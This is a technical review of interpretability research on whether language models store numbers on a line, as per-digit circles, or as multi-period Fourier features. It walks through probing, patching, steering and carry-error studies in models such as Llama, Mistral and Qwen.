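# Circular and Linear Representations of Numbers in Language Models

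## What it means to store a number on a line or on circles

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Internally, it works only with activations, long lists of numbers that change as the text passes through the network. A model that can add 375 and 12, or pick the larger of two prices, must encode some information about each number's size in those activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks compute by examining their internals, disagree about what form this information takes.

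On the number-line account, a model stores a number's value as a position along one direction of its activations, with values spaced evenly or unevenly. On the base-10 account, it stores each decimal digit separately, as an angle on a circle with ten positions. Other researchers describe the whole number using several circles with different periods, sometimes combined with a line to form a helix. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "linear", which different papers use to mean different things.

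### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the embedding is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information gathered at each position separately. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

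Tokenizers commonly treat numbers in one of two ways. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so 375 is one token. Mistral, Qwen and Gemma have tokens only for single digits, so 375 becomes 3, 7 and 5. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use multi-digit tokens, while PaLM and the early Llama use single-digit tokens. Even the newer Llama models have to split numbers above 999. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 5678 becomes 567 and 8.

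How the tokenizer splits a number determines where the model can represent its value. In Llama 3, 375 is a single token, so its embedding can hold everything about the number from the start. In Mistral, each digit is a separate token, so the last position starts with only the 5, and attention has to bring in the 3 and the 7 over the first few layers. This is why Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, which introduced the base-10 account, examined the last token of each number and left the earliest layers out of their averages.

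Tokenization also determines how much of an answer a model must compute at once. Given 347 + 231, Llama 3 has to produce 578 in a single pass through its layers, while a single-digit model has to produce only the 5 and can leave the rest for later passes. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested how this affects a model's internals by training small transformers (four layers, about 3.4 million parameters) on three-digit addition. They independently varied how the questions and the answers were split into tokens, and wrote numbers units first so that a carry never required looking ahead. When the model produced the answer one digit at a time, simple classifiers trained on its activations could recover only the next digit and stayed near chance on the other two. When the answer was a single token, all three digits could be recovered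 by the last layer. How the question was split made little difference.

When digits were in the usual order, a carry could come from the right, and later digits became partly recoverable even in models that answer digit by digit. In models with one-token questions, accuracy on the second digit rose from 12% to 69%. These are tiny models trained on one task, but Baeumel and colleagues cite a consistent earlier result in full-size models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found three separate digit pathways in models with multi-digit tokens and only one in models with single-digit tokens. A study of Llama and a study of Mistral can therefore disagree because the tokenizers differ. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, only 11 mentioned how their models split numbers, and 83 compared models across the two kinds of tokenizer without noting the difference.

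### The number 375 in four forms

On an evenly spaced line from 0 to 1,000, the number 375 sits 37.5% of the way along, and the step from 375 to 385 is as long as the step from 5 to 15. On a logarithmic line, equal ratios take up equal lengths. The position of 375 is its logarithm, 8.55 in base 2, which is 86% of the way along a line from 1 to 1,000. The step from 5 to 15 is then about 40 times as long as the step from 375 to 385.

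In the base-10 account, a number is stored on one circle per digit position instead of on a line. A digit *t* is at the point (cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10), so increasing the digit by 1 moves the point 36° around the circle. For 375, the hundreds digit 3 is at 108°, the tens digit 7 is at 252° and the units digit 5 is at 180°.

Fourier features also place numbers on circles, but the position depends on the number's entire value. In a Fourier feature of period *T*, the number *n* is represented by the cosine and sine of 2π*n*/*T*, so numbers that differ by *T* share the same point. On the circle of period 10, 375 makes 37.5 turns and ends at 180°, as do 385 and 5 after 38.5 turns and half a turn. On the circle of period 100, 375 ends at 270°, and on the circle of period 1,000 it ends at 135°. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the dominant periods in the number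 embeddings of many kinds of model are 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal notation.

For the units digit, the digit circle and the Fourier feature of period 10 are the same thing. Above the units they part ways.

| Number | Base-2 logarithm | Units-digit angle (same as *T* = 10) | Tens-digit angle | *T* = 100 angle | Hundreds-digit angle | *T* = 1,000 angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 8.53 | 0° | 252° | 252° | 108° | 133.2° |
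| 375 | 8.55 | 180° | 252° | 270° | 108° | 135° |
| 379 | 8.57 | 324° | 252° | 284.4° | 108° | 136.4° |
| 380 | 8.57 | 0° | 288° | 288° | 108° | 136.8° |

From 370 to 379, the tens digit's angle stays at 252° while the period-100 angle increases by 3.6° per unit. From 379 to 380, the tens digit's angle jumps by 36°, while the period-100 angle increases by another 3.6°.

A period-100 feature is easy to mistake for a circle of tens digits. Turning the period-100 angle back by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the position its tens digit would have on a digit circle. Rounding to the nearest digit tolerates errors of up to 18°, so a method that looks for the tens digit on a circle would score perfectly on a noise-free period-100 feature, even if the model had no digit circle. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look at how the angle changes among numbers that share a tens digit,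 or alter the angle and observe the effect.

### Three meanings of "linear"

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper on the idea that people place numerical samples along an imaginary number line. In machine learning, the phrase now refers to the broader claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Applied to numbers, "linear" can mean any of three properties. A quantity is linearly readable if weighted sums of the activations recover it, one-directional if it lies along a single direction, and evenly spaced if equal differences in value take up equal distances.

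An evenly spaced number line has all three properties. A logarithmic line is one-directional, and the number's logarithm is linearly readable, but the spacing is uneven. A digit circle has only one of the properties, linear readability. Reading a digit from it takes two weighted sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine, because some digits share a cosine. For example, 3 and 7 both have a cosine of −0.31, and only their sines (0.95 and −0.95) distinguish them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* about the circles they found for weekdays and months. Those circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of occupying a single dimension.

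*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is a central paper for the number-line account, but its title can mislead. The paper fitted its measurements to the base-2 logarithm of each number and found that the logarithm is encoded linearly, which is no evidence that the numbers are evenly spaced. "Linear" is also used in other senses. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts the one-directional reading with an algebraic one, in which scaling a feature scales its representation, and finds no consensus on which of them the hypothesis means.

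### What each account predicts

Suppose the correct answer is 375 and there is some noise in the activations. On an evenly spaced line, the noise shifts the answer to a nearby number, such as 374 or 377. On a logarithmic line, the shift grows in proportion to the number, so noise that moves 375 by 4 moves 37,500 by 400. On digit circles, the answer stays correct until the noise on some circle exceeds 18°, half the gap between adjacent digits. That circle's digit then changes, and the answer is as likely to become 475 or 385 as 376.

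Levy and Geva started from scattered errors like these. When asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They also suggest why a model might store digits instead of a value. Noise of 1% turns 120 into 121 when the value is stored on a line, but doesn't change any of its digits when each is stored separately. This argument is only suggestive, because it assumes that noise is proportional to the value, and a line with wide enough spacing compared with the noise would also be exact.

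Fourier features represent a number precisely by combining circles with different periods. If every angle for 375 is uncertain by 5°, the period-1,000 circle narrows the number to between about 361 and 389, the period-100 circle narrows the last two digits to between 74 and 76, and the period-10 circle fixes the last digit at 5. Only 375 fits all three. If the period-10 circle fails, the likely mistakes are near misses such as 374. If the period-1,000 circle is off by 36° while the others are correct, the answer is off by 100. Because Fourier features can produce both near and scattered errors, errors are a weaker test of this account than of the other two.

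Edits to the activations separate the accounts better:

- On a number line, a push along the number direction should raise 375 gradually, to 380 and then 400, with the digits changing as they must.
- On digit circles, a half turn of the tens circle should add 5 to the 7, drop the carry and give 325, with the 3 and the final 5 untouched. Levy and Geva ran this very test.
- With Fourier features, reaching 325 takes two coordinated changes: the period-100 angle from 270° to 90°, and the period-1,000 angle from 135° to 117°. A half turn of the period-100 circle alone would leave the model with an ending of 25 and a rough size of 375, which fits 325 and 425 equally well.

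### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates plus a constant, with weights fitted on known examples so that the sum predicts a quantity. Zhu and colleagues fitted theirs by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on numbers of two to ten digits, and tested them on held-out numbers. For 375, the correct output is its base-2 logarithm, 8.55. An output of 8.60 would be only slightly off on a scale that runs from about 3 to 33, but it corresponds to 388. A probe can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the value and still be too inaccurate for exact arithmetic, so Zhu and colleagues also counted how often the prediction was accurate to within 1%.

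A circular probe computes two weighted sums, fitted to the cosine and sine of a digit's angle. If the tens probe returns (−0.45, −0.85) for 375, the angle is 242°. Dividing by 36° gives 6.7, which rounds to 7. The probe itself is a linear map, and the only non-linear step is converting its output to an angle. Reading all of 375 takes three such probes, all of which must be right. A model need not store digits on circles. In the small models that Baeumel and colleagues trained with one token per number throughout, circular probes failed to recover the digits of the answer, although the models got 85% of sums right. They infer that these models stored the digits in some other shape.

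Probes only observe. The remaining methods interfere with a model while it runs.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234, which it answered correctly with 6912, and recorded its activations on a second sum, 9999 + 1234. When they copied the layer-8 activations at every digit of 9999 into the first run, the answer became 11233, which is 9999 + 1234. When they copied only those at the first digit, it became 10912, which is 9678 + 1234.

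Steering changes a chosen component of an activation to shift the output in a predicted way. Zhu and colleagues added a fixed amount along their probe's direction and counted any larger answer as a success. A stricter test is to predict the exact answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using calendar questions and Llama-3.1-8B. "Four months after March" means 3 + 4 = 7, or July. They changed the angles of the Fourier features to those for 6, which should make the model answer June.

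Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed 28 neurons in one layer's MLP, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they zeroed all the other neurons in that MLP instead, accuracy fell only to 86%.

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it at once, and patching single neurons assumes that each neuron carries one variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that avoids both problems, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The experimenter first writes a small program, with named variables, that the model might be following. Training then searches for a few directions, which need not align with any neurons, such that replacing only the part of the activation along them with the corresponding part from another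 input changes the output as the program predicts. If the columns of **R** are the directions found, the original activation **h**ₒ becomes **h**ₒ + **R**(**R**ᵀ**h**_c − **R**ᵀ**h**ₒ), where **h**_c is the activation from the other input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a network of two hidden neurons that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so each neuron carries a mixture of the two. If we run the network on (false, true) but copy in the first neuron's value from a run on (true, true), the output should switch to "true", but it doesn't. The same swap works if we first rotate the neurons' values back by 20°.

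Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the predicted output. In one test by Feucht and colleagues, the original question was "two months after April" and the other was "six months after October". Swapping only the starting month should produce "December", two months after October. DAS trains its directions to produce the effect that IIA measures, so a high score still needs independent checks.

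### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and the model uses it if altering it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from wide areas of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it.

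Zhu and colleagues found the same gap with numbers. Their probes could recover the first number of a sum at every later token of the question, including ordinary words. Patching those words had almost no effect on the answer, but patching the number's own tokens in the early layers changed it greatly. Zhu and colleagues concluded that at most positions the model had merely "memorized" the value.

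Linear readability is still worth taking seriously because the next layer also begins by forming weighted sums, so what a linear probe can extract is at least in a convenient format for later processing. *Use and usability* (2026) sets out this reasoning for brains and networks, but adds that real neurons can perform non-linear operations, so a linear test may be too strict about what counts as available.

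Interventions give better evidence that a model uses a representation, but they have limits. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an ablation may show that a component matters without showing what it does, and other components may partly make up for the loss. Suppose the model's answer is 375. If editing the tens circle changes the answer to 325, that is good evidence that the model uses a digit circle. A change to just any wrong number is not good evidence, because almost any large disturbance would cause one. If the answer stays at 375, the model may not use the circle, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

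A model may also hold a second copy of a number. Levy and Geva allow for this, since they did not show that digit circles are the only representation. A line takes up one dimension and three digit circles take up six, so both fit easily in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that some of the conflicting results may be different views of one representation. For example, a logarithmic scale is almost evenly spaced over a short range, with steps that vary by less than 3% between 370 and 380.

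The clearest case so far of a curve and a line coexisting comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) found that the model's activations place numbers along a decodable curve, but that the model largely relies on a single direction when it picks the larger of two numbers. It could still use the curve for addition.

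## The number-line claim, 2019 to early 2024

Researchers were extracting the size of numbers from neural networks years before the debate over linear and circular representations. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) started from NAQANet, a reading-comprehension model that learned only from passages, questions and answers and had no component for representing magnitude. It still scored 89 out of 100 on questions about which of two things was larger or longer, compared with 49 on the whole test. Wallace and colleagues reasoned that the information about size had to come from the embeddings, so they probed those.

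Wallace and colleagues took embeddings from word2vec and GloVe, which assign one fixed vector to each word, and from ELMo and BERT, two early language models. The probe had to turn the vector for "71" into the value 71.0. They trained it on a random 80% of the whole numbers in a range and tested it on the other 20%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for numbers from 0 to 999. Always guessing the middle of that range would give an error of about 289.

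| Embedding | Linear probe | Three-layer network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 275 | 293 |
| word2vec | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| GloVe | 23.3 | 13.8 |
| ELMo | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| BERT | 64.4 | 29.0 |

For numbers below 100, the linear probe could compete with the network, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that a linear subspace captures magnitude over small ranges. For numbers up to 999, the network's error was at least a third lower than the linear probe's, so the linear probe recovered only part of the numerical information in these embeddings.

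Wallace and colleagues also probed an untrained network that reads numbers character by character and has random weights. Its error was 9.7, lower than all the others. The network scrambles the digits without losing them, and the probe learns to work out the value from what is left, so a successful probe may show only that the digits are still present. Probes can also fail when they are given the value directly. When the input was only the number's logarithm, the probe had a typical error of 276 on numbers up to 9,999, compared with 174 for GloVe vectors.

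The probes also failed outside their training range. When trained on numbers from −500 to 500, the BERT probe gave answers near 500 for most larger numbers, and the word2vec probe's answers fell as the numbers rose. If the numbers lay on a true number line, the answers should have kept rising, but the failure may come from the probe networks, which are known to extrapolate badly.

### Birth years and populations

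Earlier work had studied written numbers in word vectors. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied numeric facts in Meta's Llama 2. They asked the model for birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each property. They took the activation at the end of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and fitted a partial least squares regression. This method finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with a target, in this case the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct.

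With seven such directions, the regression predicted the birth years that Llama 2 13B gave with an *R*² of 0.91, where *R*² is the share of the variation in the target that a prediction accounts for. *R*² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties but only 0.43 for elevation. Nearly all the recoverable information about a property occupied two to six dimensions in the models, so these were not number lines in the strict sense. Heinzerling and Inui use the word "direction" for a subspace of any dimension.

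They also ran a causal test, pushing the activations along one direction at a time and asking the question again. Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. Pushing one way along the fifth direction lowered the answer to 1880, and pushing the other way raised it through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. The rank correlation between push and answer was 0.98, where 1 means that the answer never moves the wrong way. The first direction did less well, although it was the best single predictor of birth years. Increasingly large backward pushes along it gave 1882, then 1619, then 1888.

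How well a regression could predict a property was a poor guide to how well the property could be steered. Elevation was the hardest property to predict but among the easiest to steer, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 over 100 new places. Population was much easier to predict, but its steering correlation was only 0.65.

The steps were also uneven. The model put the population of Zittau, a German town, at 40,000. The first upward step raised this to 10 million, and later steps gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which look like the populations of China and the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui therefore call the representation monotonic but not linear. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, pushes meant for one property moved unrelated properties almost as reliably (0.53 against 0.65 for the intended one), so that model may have a general direction for "more" and "less". Some of this effect is expected,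 since someone born later usually dies later. We cannot infer from a direction for "more" how a model stores the 375 in a sum.

### Probing the numbers in a sum

Zhu and colleagues studied written numbers in a paper they posted in January 2024 and published in the COLING conference proceedings a year later. They gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which all split numbers into single digits, prompts such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" Each prompt added two numbers of the same length, and there were 1,000 sums for each length from 2 to 10 digits.

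At every layer, Zhu and colleagues fitted one probe to the first number, using the activation at its last digit, and another to the second number in the same way. A third probe predicted the model's answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of it. Each probe is a set of weights **W** and a constant *b* that minimise

‖log₂ **X** − **HW** − *b*‖² + λ‖**W**‖²

where **H** holds one activation per sum, **X** holds the true numbers (or the model's answers, for the third probe), and λ is 0.1. The second term is the ridge penalty, which matters when a probe has 4,096 weights or more and only 7,200 sums to learn from.

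Correlations and *R*² were high at every layer of all three models, dipping slightly towards the last layers. Subtraction gave similar results. These scores are less impressive than they sound because the numbers covered nine orders of magnitude. A rule that used only a number's digit count, predicting the average logarithm for that length, would reach an *R*² of about 0.99 on this dataset.

In layer 0 of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length, so a plot of predictions against true values showed horizontal bands. The predictions followed the true values closely by layer 10 but were noisy again by layer 30. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its length in tokens and then refines the estimate.

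Two checks show that the later probes detected more than a number's length. In the first, Zhu and colleagues used probes to predict a random number that did not appear in the prompt but had as many digits as the numbers that did. Probes for the numbers in the prompt did consistently better. In the second, they used only 8-digit numbers and probed the value so far at each token. For example, the target at the 3 of 12345678 was 123. Length could not help the probes in this test, and the correlations stayed above 0.998.

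At every layer, however, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true number. The scale is so wide that even a probe with an *R*² of 0.999 would typically be off by about 0.27 in the base-2 logarithm, or roughly a fifth of the number.

Zhu and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The models might store numbers in a non-linear form that a linear probe can only approximate, or the stored values themselves might be imprecise. To test the first, they trained two-layer neural networks with 256 hidden units as probes. These did no better than the linear probes, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

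That conclusion is premature. A network this size has about a million weights to fit on only a few thousand sums, and nothing in its design favours digits or circles over any other pattern. Its failure shows only that this probe did not predict the logarithm any better. A poor result can come from a poorly chosen probe. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) later reported almost perfect decoding of numbers from input embeddings, using a probe designed for wave-like patterns.

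### A logarithmic line

Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability. A ten-digit number can be a hundred million times as large as a two-digit one, so the largest numbers would almost entirely determine the fit of a regression on the raw values. But this choice means that the results can support only a logarithmic line, not an evenly spaced one.

The experiment doesn't establish logarithmic spacing either, since Zhu and colleagues compared the logarithm with no other scale. They mention one alternative, the floating-point format that computers use, which stores a number's order of magnitude separately from its leading digits. Suppose a model similarly recorded a number's length and its position among numbers of that length, with those positions evenly spaced. A probe that added the two would still match the logarithm with an *R*² above 0.999. Distinguishing this scheme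 from logarithmic spacing requires experiments on the spacing itself, which other researchers ran in 2025 and 2026.

### Steering the answer

Zhu and colleagues ran their causal tests on Mistral-7B with four-digit additions, most of which it answers correctly. For steering, they took the probe that predicts the model's answer, scaled its weights to a direction **d** of length 1, and added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

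**h**′ = **h** + α**d**, with **d** = **W**/‖**W**‖ and α = 2

They did this in six consecutive layers, for every token the model generated, and counted a trial as a success if the answer became larger. Across 1,000 sums, the highest success rate was 73%, in layers 14 to 19. With five layers, the highest was 69.8%. They found that several layers had to be changed together, perhaps because the other layers otherwise undo the change.

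Zhu and colleagues compared steering with two baselines, one that added a random direction to the activation and a "null" intervention that added the activation's own direction. They plot the baselines without printing their values, and state only that steering beat the null baseline "by a large margin". The null baseline is easier to beat than the random one, which at least disturbs the model. Adding an activation's own direction only makes it longer, and each layer of Mistral rescales its input to a standard length before using it. The null intervention should therefore rarely change the answer, and an unchanged answer counts as a failure.

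Reversing the experiment gives better evidence. With α = −2, the answers became smaller, and the success rate varied across layers in much the same way as before. If steering merely garbled the answers, the sign of α should not matter, so the direction does seem to be related to the size of the answers.

Making the answer larger is still a very easy test to pass. For 2936 + 3519, Mistral normally answers 6455, but after steering in layers 14 to 19 it answered 12515. The same steering produced gibberish in layers 0 to 5 and changed nothing in layers 25 to 30. The new answer is nearly double the old one, but it also has an extra digit, which makes any whole number larger. A direction that affected only the answer's length, or only its first digit, could pass this test. On a logarithmic line, the same steering should multiply every answer by about the same factor. Zhu and colleagues could have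 checked this, but they counted only whether the answer grew.

They did try to set an exact value, but they describe the experiment only in an appendix. If the probe's reading is *o*, adding *o*′**W**/‖**W**‖² to the activation raises the reading to exactly *o* + *o*′. On the logarithmic scale, an *o*′ of 1 should double the answer. The edit changed the probe's reading but not the model's answer.

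This failure is more informative than the 73%, because an exact shift should work under the number-line account. It doesn't refute that account, since the weights that best read a quantity from noisy activations need not point along the direction in which the model stores it. The edit could therefore fail even if the model has a number line. Zhu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which they did not develop. Adding a vector may push the activation out of the region that the model can interpret, and the activation would have to be "rotated" instead to stay inside it.

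### Patching one digit at a time

The paper's clearest result comes from its patching experiment and fits badly with its title. Zhu and colleagues copied activations from 9999 + 1234 into 5678 + 1234, both at all four digits together, which gave 11233, and at each digit separately.

At the 7, a probe can read the value so far, 567, and at the 8 it can read the whole number, 5678. In the run with 9999, the values at the same tokens are 999 and 9999. If later layers used these values, a patch at the 8 should have the same effect as replacing the whole number. The third column of the table gives the answer the model would produce if it took the value so far from the patched token and appended the remaining digits.

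| Digit patched | Value so far, before and after the patch | Answer if the model used that value | Mistral's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 → 9 | 10912 | 10912 |
| 6 | 56 → 99 | 11212 | 7212 |
| 7 | 567 → 999 | 11232 | 6932 |
| 8 | 5678 → 9999 | 11233 | 6913 |

Each patch changed only one digit of the first number. The answer 6932 is 5698 + 1234, and 6913 is 5679 + 1234. The two predictions agree only at the first digit, because the value so far is then just that digit. At the last position, a probe could read the number 9999, but the model used only a 9 for the units.

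So the probes detected real information that the model did not use in this calculation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model rebuilds the value at each token instead of extending the previous token's value. Whatever the reason, a model that added by combining two positions on a number line would not need to collect the digits one by one. The base-10 account, which Levy and Geva proposed later that year, predicts digit-by-digit use. But the experiment does not show that the digits lie on circles, because any separate code for each digit would give the same four answers.

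In early layers, patching the last digit had a larger effect than expected from its place value, and Zhu and colleagues could not explain why.

### Readable at every token, used at few

The values that probes could read at later words also went largely unused. Zhu and colleagues judged this by how far a patch moved the answer:

*E* = |*o** − *o*| / |*o*′ − *o*|

Here *o* is the normal answer, *o*′ is the answer when the first number really is 9999, and *o** is the answer after the patch. If the model took the value of the first number from the patched token, *E* would be close to 1. At words and punctuation it was almost 0, except at the last token of the prompt. (For words before the first number this is guaranteed, because a transformer passes information only forwards and the activations there are identical in both runs. The words after it are the real test.)

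The measure is crude, and Zhu and colleagues intend it only as a qualitative guide. In the 5678 example, the patch at the 5 scores 0.93 and the patch at the 8 scores 0.0002, although both changed their digit exactly as expected. A score near 0 at the word "and" shows that the model doesn't take the number's overall size from there, but the score could easily be near 0 even if the model takes the final digit from that word.

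Before layer 14, patching the digits of the numbers changed the answer greatly, while patching the last token of the prompt did little. After layer 20, the reverse was true. Zhu and colleagues infer that the early layers process the numbers in the question and the later layers work out the result. Steering worked best in layers 14 to 19, where this shift takes place, and it used the probe for the answer rather than the probes for the two numbers being added.

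These results don't completely rule out a number line. The patching results are evidence against Mistral-7B using one to represent the numbers in the question when it adds them. The steering results concern the answer, and a rough representation of its size might still influence what the model writes. But no experiment in the paper shows that the model gets the answer's exact digits from a position on a line, and the one attempt to set the digits through such a position failed.

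A last experiment shows that models can fail to use much of the number information that probes can read from their activations. All three models become worse at addition as numbers get longer, with a sharp drop at six digits that is steepest in the LLaMA-2 models. Zhu and colleagues added the probes' estimates of the two numbers and compared the result with the models' answers. The sums of the estimates were rarely exact but stayed close to the correct answer, while the models' own answers were often far off.

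## The base-10 claim, October 2024

The patching experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggested that Mistral-7B adds numbers using their separate digits rather than their overall values. A month before the Zhu paper appeared, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Successor Heads* that other models have features that track a number's last digit.

Gould and colleagues were studying attention heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "2" to "3". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters and looked most closely at one in Pythia-1.4B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few reusable features, on the head's input activations. For each number token, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same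 last digit tended to share this feature. On average, 58.5% of the tokens with a given last digit had the same most important feature.

Gould and colleagues were able to swap these features. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth", as it should after "seventh". Swaps to a larger digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Swaps to a smaller digit mostly failed, and two-thirds of those in the twenties gave a result ten too high. Gould and colleagues infer that the head also uses other numerical information that favours larger numbers, which their features don't capture.

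They also trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of number tokens up to 500. It was correct on 94 of 102 tokens of other kinds, including number words, Roman numerals and months, so the model seems to use one format for all of them. That format need not be a circle, since Gould and colleagues found ten separate directions, one per digit. For the last digit, the base-10 account and a Fourier feature of period 10 coincide. The tens and hundreds digits were still unexplored when Levy and Geva posted their paper in October 2024.

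### Errors scattered across digits

Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right. There are about 10¹⁴ such sums, too many for it to have memorised the answers, so its mistakes might help show how it calculates. Levy and Geva gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the errors were random, only about one in ten would be. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last.

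GPT-4o was too accurate for this test, so Levy and Geva gave it sums of 15 numbers. Most of its errors were again multiples of 10, and with longer numbers it also made errors that were multiples of 100 and 1,000.

They also asked Llama which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit. Accuracy was 94% when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit. If Llama represented numbers as noisy points on a line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921, but it made more mistakes when the hundreds digit differed (356) than when the units digit did (259).

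This is hard to reconcile with a number line, but the experiment's design allows another explanation. Levy and Geva report between 4,410 and 4,491 answers for each digit position, which has 4,500 pairs, so they apparently asked about each pair in only one order. A model that tends to name the first number, or the second, would make mistakes at every distance. Hindupur and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers mostly along a single direction, which is another reason for caution.

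### Carrying and output errors

The base-10 account predicts scattered errors, but these could also have causes other than how a model stores numbers. Addition takes several steps between reading the numbers and writing the answer, and mistakes in those steps can produce scattered errors too.

Levy and Geva give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. The units add up to 23, so 2 carries into the tens column. If the model carries only 1, it answers 823, which is off by 10 however it stores the four numbers. If it loses the carry into the hundreds column, it answers 733. Levy and Geva also mention 633 as a likely wrong answer, which no single lost carry can explain. Errors of one unit in one digit therefore fit either a lost carry or a misread digit, while larger ones favour a misread digit.

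Carrying is hard for a language model because it writes the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out the columns to the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens column adds up to 28, and whether it carries 2 or 3 depends on the units. A model that looks no further than the tens can't determine which. If it picks 2, it answers 801 instead of 901.

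With two numbers, the carry is uncertain for only one of the 19 possible column sums. With four numbers, it is uncertain for 9 of 37, and the same count gives 36 of 64 for seven numbers. This rule predicts many errors of exactly 10 or 100 on the sums that Levy and Geva used.

The evidence for the rule is decent but weaker than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% that Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B achieved. But that calculation treats all 19 column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the problematic sum of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the rule predicts 95%, and the models mostly exceeded that. The targeted tests are more convincing, because both models did poorly on exactly those sums in which the tens column adds up to 9. Llama 3 8B showed the same weakness on six-digit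 numbers. It handled carries into the thousands that began in the hundreds column, but its accuracy fell sharply when the carry began in the tens column and passed through a hundreds column that added up to 9. In Levy and Geva's experiments, though, each answer fit into one token, so Llama never had to predict a carry from a later token.

Carry errors are also common in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 55.6% to 92.4% of errors, depending on the model. Models either misaligned the two numbers, or they carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Errors in these borderline columns were roughly independent, so if *p* is the chance of an error in each, a sum with *n* of them came out right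 with probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

These borderline mistakes complicate the argument from scattered errors, because 9 and 10 differ by only one. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a similar result for ten-digit addition, where errors were often off by one and clustered where the carry was close to a whole-number boundary. The number-line account predicts noise in a graded quantity, and such noise can therefore produce an answer with one wrong digit in the middle.

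The way a model writes its answer can also affect its accuracy. *Tokenization counts* reports that when digits were grouped in threes from the left and the answer was longer than the numbers being added, the model always got the fourth digit wrong, which is the first digit of the second token. The number of carries made little difference. Token boundaries can't explain errors in Llama's one-token answers, but those errors could come from having a separate pathway for each digit of the answer, which *Modular Arithmetic* found in models with multi-digit tokens.

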